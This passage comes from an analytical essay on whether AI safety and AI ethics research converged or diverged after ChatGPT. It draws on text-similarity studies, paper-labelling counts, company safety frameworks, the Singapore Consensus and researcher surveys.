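The best evidence for convergence is that safety and ethics papers have become more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns a text into a series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Unlike the co-authorship figures, their results show a trend. The average similarity between the two fields' papers rose over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics papers.

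The growing similarity between the two fields' papers is still weak evidence that their priorities moved closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Both fields also turned to studying language models in these years, and a paper on stereotypes in chatbots shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on tricking chatbots into giving dangerous instructions. The texts could have become more similar even if every author had kept the same top three risks.

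The fields have converged somewhat in their institutions and the problems they share. Researchers have founded an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, although Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Among the 163 papers, about three quarters from each field questioned what tests of AI systems can establish. People from several fields have signed the same public statements. But researchers can agree that a test is poor, or that AI needs more attention, and still rank AI's dangers differently.

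The argument that the fields remain divided is based on what their papers are about. Silva found that safety papers rarely mention direct harm to society, and that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm as a safety problem. Silva had said beforehand what would count against the expectation of separation, such as research on race growing alongside safety research at the mainstream conferences, and concluded that the expectation held. That makes the result more persuasive than a pattern noticed afterwards.

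AI companies' safety frameworks show the same division. According to Silva, most of them require action when a model becomes dangerous in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but have no similar requirement for discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI developer Cohere are exceptions. Some prominent researchers have also ranked the risks. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

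This is good evidence that the fields differ, but not that they diverged after ChatGPT. If fairness scholars and safety researchers shared none of their top three concerns in 2022, the overlap could not shrink further. Their disagreement is older than ChatGPT, since some scholars were complaining in 2016 that fears about the future drew attention away from existing systems. ChatGPT made the argument more prominent and gave both sides more to argue about.

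More of the evidence fits the explanation that fields added subjects to their lists of priorities. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), written after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, sets out research priorities for AI safety. It covers how to assess loss-of-control risk and also calls for ways to measure AI's effects on labour, misinformation and privacy. It does not rank these subjects, but loss of control gets its own subsection, while the other three appear together as examples of social impact. Safety researchers can add such subjects without giving any others lower priority.

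When labelling individual papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used "bias in automated decision-making" 843 times, compared with 15 times for job losses and falling wages and eight for political misinformation written with language models. A literature can therefore cover all these risks and still be mostly about one of them. The counts combine papers from many years, so they can't be used to determine when researchers began studying the less common topics.

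Researchers also readily accept new concerns when they don't have to give existing ones less priority. In Field's small survey, most respondents wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Neither question asked them to rank catastrophic risks above other concerns.

Part of the expansion may come from changes in how AI safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp disciplinary line between catastrophic harms and other harms. This is reasonable, since a flaw that makes a model unreliable can cause both. But if safety researchers adopted the broader definition, their list would include bias and privacy, and its whole-list overlap with fairness research would jump even if nobody started a new project.

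In three of the fields, older concerns seem to have stayed near the top as researchers added new risks to their lists. Fairness scholars kept publishing on discrimination while they took up generative AI. Job displacement was the only risk the economists named in their 2026 statement, and misinformation researchers still considered platforms their biggest concern that year. The pattern is less certain in machine learning. Nobody recorded the field's full ranking of risks before 2023, and its last detailed ranking came before the 2026 alarm over self-improving AI, so loss of control may have risen into the top three without any survey showing it.
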